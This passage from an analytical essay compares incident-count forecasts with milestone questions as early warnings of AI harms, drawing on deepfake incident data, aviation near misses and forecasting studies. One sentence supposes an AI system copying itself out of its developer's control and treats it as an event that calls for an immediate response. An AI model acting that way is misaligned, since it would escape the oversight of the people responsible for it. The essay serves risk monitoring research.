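If the adverts double, the total count almost doubles, but the expected number of disasters rises by only 20%. If the grid disruptions double, the total count rises by only 2%, but the expected number of disasters rises by 80%. An alarm based on the total count would detect the increase in adverts but miss the increase in grid disruptions, which matters more.

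The weights are hard to estimate. Engineers know in detail how a reactor's pumps and valves can fail together, and they have decades of records for each part. Nobody knows as much about how an AI agent's small mistakes become large ones, so the weights would mostly be expert guesses. Even rough guesses would probably be better than weighting every entry equally.

Aviation offers better evidence that near misses can identify a danger. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board then examined flight data from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner came close to each other near the airport, including 85 when they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The near misses plainly had the same cause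 as the crash. But investigators looked at this airport because a crash had happened there, so the figures don't show how many airports with similar near misses never have a crash.

AI has no incident records comparable to aviation's. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of workers. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for recording near misses involving AI.

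Heavy-tailed losses make it harder still to learn about disasters from smaller incidents. Losses have a heavy tail when a few enormous ones account for much of the total. In a common model, the share of losses larger than x is

(x₀/x)^α

where x₀ is the smallest loss on record and α describes how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, one loss in 10,000 is more than 10,000 times the smallest. If α is 1.2, only one in 63,000 is. With 50 losses on record, an estimate of α could well be off by that much, so the forecast of huge losses could be wrong by a factor of six even if the total count is right. The formula may also stop working beyond the range of past losses.

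Losses can also change in size without changing in number. If criminals use a better AI tool to attack banks instead of pensioners, the number of frauds might stay the same or fall while the largest losses grow. Counting frauds above $1 million would give a better warning of this than counting all frauds.

The second claim is therefore most believable when applied to one kind of harm. Minor robotaxi collisions probably provide some evidence about the risk of fatal ones, because the same sensors and software are involved. But a rise in deepfake scams is almost no help in predicting whether someone will use AI to make a biological weapon.

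### The deepfake study

Abraham and colleagues report what looks like an early warning in 296 deepfake incidents from the AIID, covering March 2017 to September 2025. Raw counts surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake tools, the team dated the main shift to March 2022, almost a year earlier.

They predicted each month's count from a time trend, Google searches and GitHub stars, then took the difference between the actual and predicted counts on a log scale. A program searched this series for shifts in its average and found two. It applied a penalty for each shift so that it wouldn't mark every small fluctuation. The risk signal was below its long-run average for most of the five years before March 2022 and averaged above it over the next 43 months.

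The program selected March 2022 using the whole series, which runs through September 2025 and includes the surge of 2023. The prediction model also used all 103 months. An analyst in the spring of 2022 had none of the later data, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have given a warning at the time. A fair test would repeat the analysis with only the data available in April 2022, then May, and so on, and record when the shift first appears.

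The date also depends on the settings. With a lower penalty, the program found five periods, and the jump to a high level came in January 2023, when the raw counts surged. When Abraham and colleagues changed how quickly old GitHub stars lose weight, the main break moved to February 2022. One of these checks put it in September 2021, although its stated settings match those of the main analysis. In every version, risk was low at first and higher later, but that is a much weaker finding than a warning in March 2022.

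Few incidents support the earlier date. The last ten months of 2022 had perhaps seven deepfake incidents, at about 0.7 a month. At the earlier rate of 0.3 a month, an analyst would have expected three. If the rate had not changed, seven or more would still occur about 3% of the time, and an analyst who could choose the starting date after seeing the data would find a rise this large more often.

Abraham and colleagues also set an alarm threshold at two standard deviations above the average, and no month crossed it, even in 2023. They interpret this as a shift to a permanently higher level without a sudden outbreak. The threshold therefore gave no warning during the largest rise in the data.

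A much simpler alarm, set to sound at five or more deepfake incidents in a month, would have done better. At the earlier rate of 0.7 incidents a month, it would have given a false alarm about once in 15 years, even allowing for bursts with k = 2. At the rate of 6.7 a month from January 2023, with Poisson counts, it would have sounded in 80% of months. If the AIID's editors added incidents promptly, an analyst could probably have detected the surge within a month or two, though only after the extra harm had begun.

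To correct for late reports, Abraham and colleagues multiplied the most recent month's count by up to five. This is reasonable on average, but it could make one unusual entry in that month look like five.

### Whether anyone can respond

A warning about self-driving cars can go to companies and regulators who are able to act on it. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its autonomous driving, several states tightened their requirements, and the industry did less testing on public roads. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfakes, where thousands of people had already copied the free software, so no company could recall it.

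They suggest that interventions can still work when they reach a platform that many people use. In their data, the risk signal fell sharply after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, while the EU's AI Act had no clear effect. But they compared only the three months before each event with the three months after. The AIID had just 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in 2020, so the TikTok result probably depends on one or two incidents. Using the same method, they found that risk rose sharply after Facebook launched a competition to detect deepfakes, and it is hard to believe that the competition caused the rise. The general point about platforms is plausible, but these results add little support for it.

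How people respond to an alarm also depends on how many alarms they have to check. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies' automated monitors already produce many alerts that staff must sort by hand. A regulator with two analysts might prefer an alarm that takes four months and is usually right to one that takes two months and is usually wrong.

The time available to respond depends on the harm. If a scam is slowly becoming more common, banks can still use a warning that comes two months after the rise begins. If a new AI system could cause a disaster in its first week, a monthly count is too slow, however good the statistics are.

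### What milestone questions do better

If a harm has never happened, its count of zero is weak evidence about its rate. A harm with a steady rate of 0.3 a year still has a 5% chance of not happening for ten years. Forecasters can still put a probability on a first event by reasoning about how it might happen. For example, LEAP's median expert gave the first government restriction on an AI release a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

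For some harms, one event is enough to justify action. Allévius and Höhle point out that a single case of Ebola is a serious threat to public health, while only a large cluster of campylobacter infections calls for a response. An AI system copying itself out of its developer's control would be more like Ebola, so nobody should wait for the monthly average to double before responding.

Milestones can also come before any harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners who had assumed slow progress would have to revise their plans. Such milestones could give much earlier warning than an incident count, provided that the ability leads to the harm.

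A response to a milestone is also easier to agree on in advance. A government could decide today to require outside testing once a model passes a specified test, which would leave less to argue about when one does. A count can trigger an agreed response too, but if the threshold is 100 and the database shows 101, companies will argue about whether some entries are duplicates. Milestones can also lead to disputes. For example, the US order of June 2026 restricted two AI models but didn't meet the wording of LEAP's question.

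### Choosing milestones that would change minds

A milestone is a useful warning only if reaching it would change what people expect. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding such milestones. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person named events that would noticeably change their probability estimate, and the researchers turned these into 75 forecasting questions.

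Superforecasters then estimated how likely some of these events were, and how likely extinction would be if each one did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much its answer should change a person's forecast on average. A question about a shocking event scores low if the event is almost certain not to happen.

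One simple way to calculate this uses variance. Suppose someone gives a disaster a 10% chance. A warning event has a 20% chance of happening, and the disaster's probability would be 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The variance of a yes/no outcome with a 10% chance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The expected reduction from learning the answer is

0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.01

so the question removes about 11% of the uncertainty. If the warning event had only a 0.1% chance but would still raise the disaster's probability to 30%, the question would remove less than 0.05%.

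McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all of the popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
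|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or other basic freedoms by 2030? | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | 1.68% |
| Most informative of the popular questions | 0.28% |

Only seven or eight superforecasters supplied these ratings, and all were fairly sceptical of extinction. Eleven experts who were more worried ranked the questions differently. Even the best question left almost 94% of the uncertainty. The scores also depend on how people say they would change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

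A question can have a high value of information and still give little early warning. The most informative question in the table is about large-scale deaths, so many people would already be dead when it resolved "yes". Choosing a warning requires a second measure, such as how many years usually pass between the milestone and the disaster, which the study didn't estimate.

The study also does not show that milestones are better than rates. The revenue question has a yes/no answer, but it is about a growth rate. Another question from the interviews depends on a count, because it resolves yes if, by 2040, AI used by a major company has caused at least two disasters within five years, each with 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

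### Direct comparisons

The fairest test would give the same forecasters both kinds of question, allow each kind the same number of false alarms, and compare the lead times. Research on epidemics and armed conflict comes close to this test but doesn't fully match it.

In *Tactical vs. strategic*, Fuad, Milki and Al Aziz (2026) compared models of dengue fever in 11 districts of Bangladesh. Prophet forecast case numbers most accurately overall, but SARIMAX was best at warning of an outbreak one month ahead. Its alerts were correct 89% of the time, and it caught 82% of the outbreaks. The model with the most accurate counts doesn't necessarily give the best warnings, because an error of 500 cases hardly matters for a warning unless it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the outbreak threshold. But both models forecast counts, so the study compares two ways of scoring a count forecast, not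 two kinds of question. Fuad and colleagues caution that the alert scores don't use the same threshold for every model.

Conflict researchers disagree about what to forecast. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) argues that the number of deaths is the natural target and that reducing it to "conflict" or "no conflict" is artificial. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) argues that a probability distribution over deaths is more useful to governments than a single number or a yes/no forecast, especially before large-scale violence breaks out in a mostly peaceful place. These are reasons to forecast counts, but they don't show whether counts or yes/no forecasts give earlier warning.

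*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using rate forecasts as early warnings. In places without recent violence, a model minimises its average error by forecasting zero deaths every month. Those forecasts are nearly always right, but they miss every new war. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts zero AI-caused blackouts each month could have an excellent score until the first blackout, but would give no warning of it.

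The closest work on AI also leaves open whether rates give earlier warning of severe harm. LEAP asks about both milestones and yearly totals but hasn't compared them as warnings. *Conditional Trees* compares milestone questions with one another, and Abraham and colleagues look only at counts. The arguments for rates depend mostly on simple models and on evidence from other fields.

Researchers could start a test now by collecting monthly count forecasts and rolling 12-month milestone forecasts from the same people, with alarm levels fixed in advance. They could follow the example of the VIEWS challenge, in which teams published their models before the forecast period began, so nobody could adjust a method after seeing the outcome. The test would have to use moderately serious harms, such as frauds above $1 million, because disasters are too rare to settle the question within a few years.

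### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine the two is to ask for the probability that a count will exceed a level that matters. *A systematic review of published literature on mosquito control action thresholds* found that this is common in disease control, where a warning goes out if the chance of exceeding a set number of cases is high enough. How high it needs to be depends on costs. If temporary staff cost $20,000 and an unexpected backlog costs $100,000, a manager should hire them when the chance of a backlog is above 20%.

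This works only if the forecast represents uncertainty accurately. Suppose an office can handle 150 reports a quarter and expects 130. The chance of getting more than 150 is 4% under a Poisson forecast and 24% under a negative binomial forecast with k = 20, so the manager would hire more staff only under the second forecast.

Forecasters can also make a milestone question depend on a count. They could ask, "How likely is a single AI-enabled fraud of more than $100 million in 2028 if the AIID lists more than 100 voice-cloning incidents for 2027, and how likely is it if the AIID lists 100 or fewer?" Answers of 30% and 10% would mean the forecasters think the count is a useful warning of large frauds, while 15% for both would mean they don't. This tests whether people believe that frequent and severe incidents share causes, which separate forecasts would leave unclear. Forecasting sites can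 already ask conditional questions, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction from AI under both answers to each of four warning questions.

*The geometry of conflict* suggests judging conflict forecasting models by their errors where fighting is under way and by whether they predict new outbreaks elsewhere. For AI, this would mean asking a milestone question about a kind of harm until it first happens, and a count question from then on. After the first AI-caused blackout, for example, a grid operator would want to know how many more to expect in the next 12 months and how many might last longer than a day.
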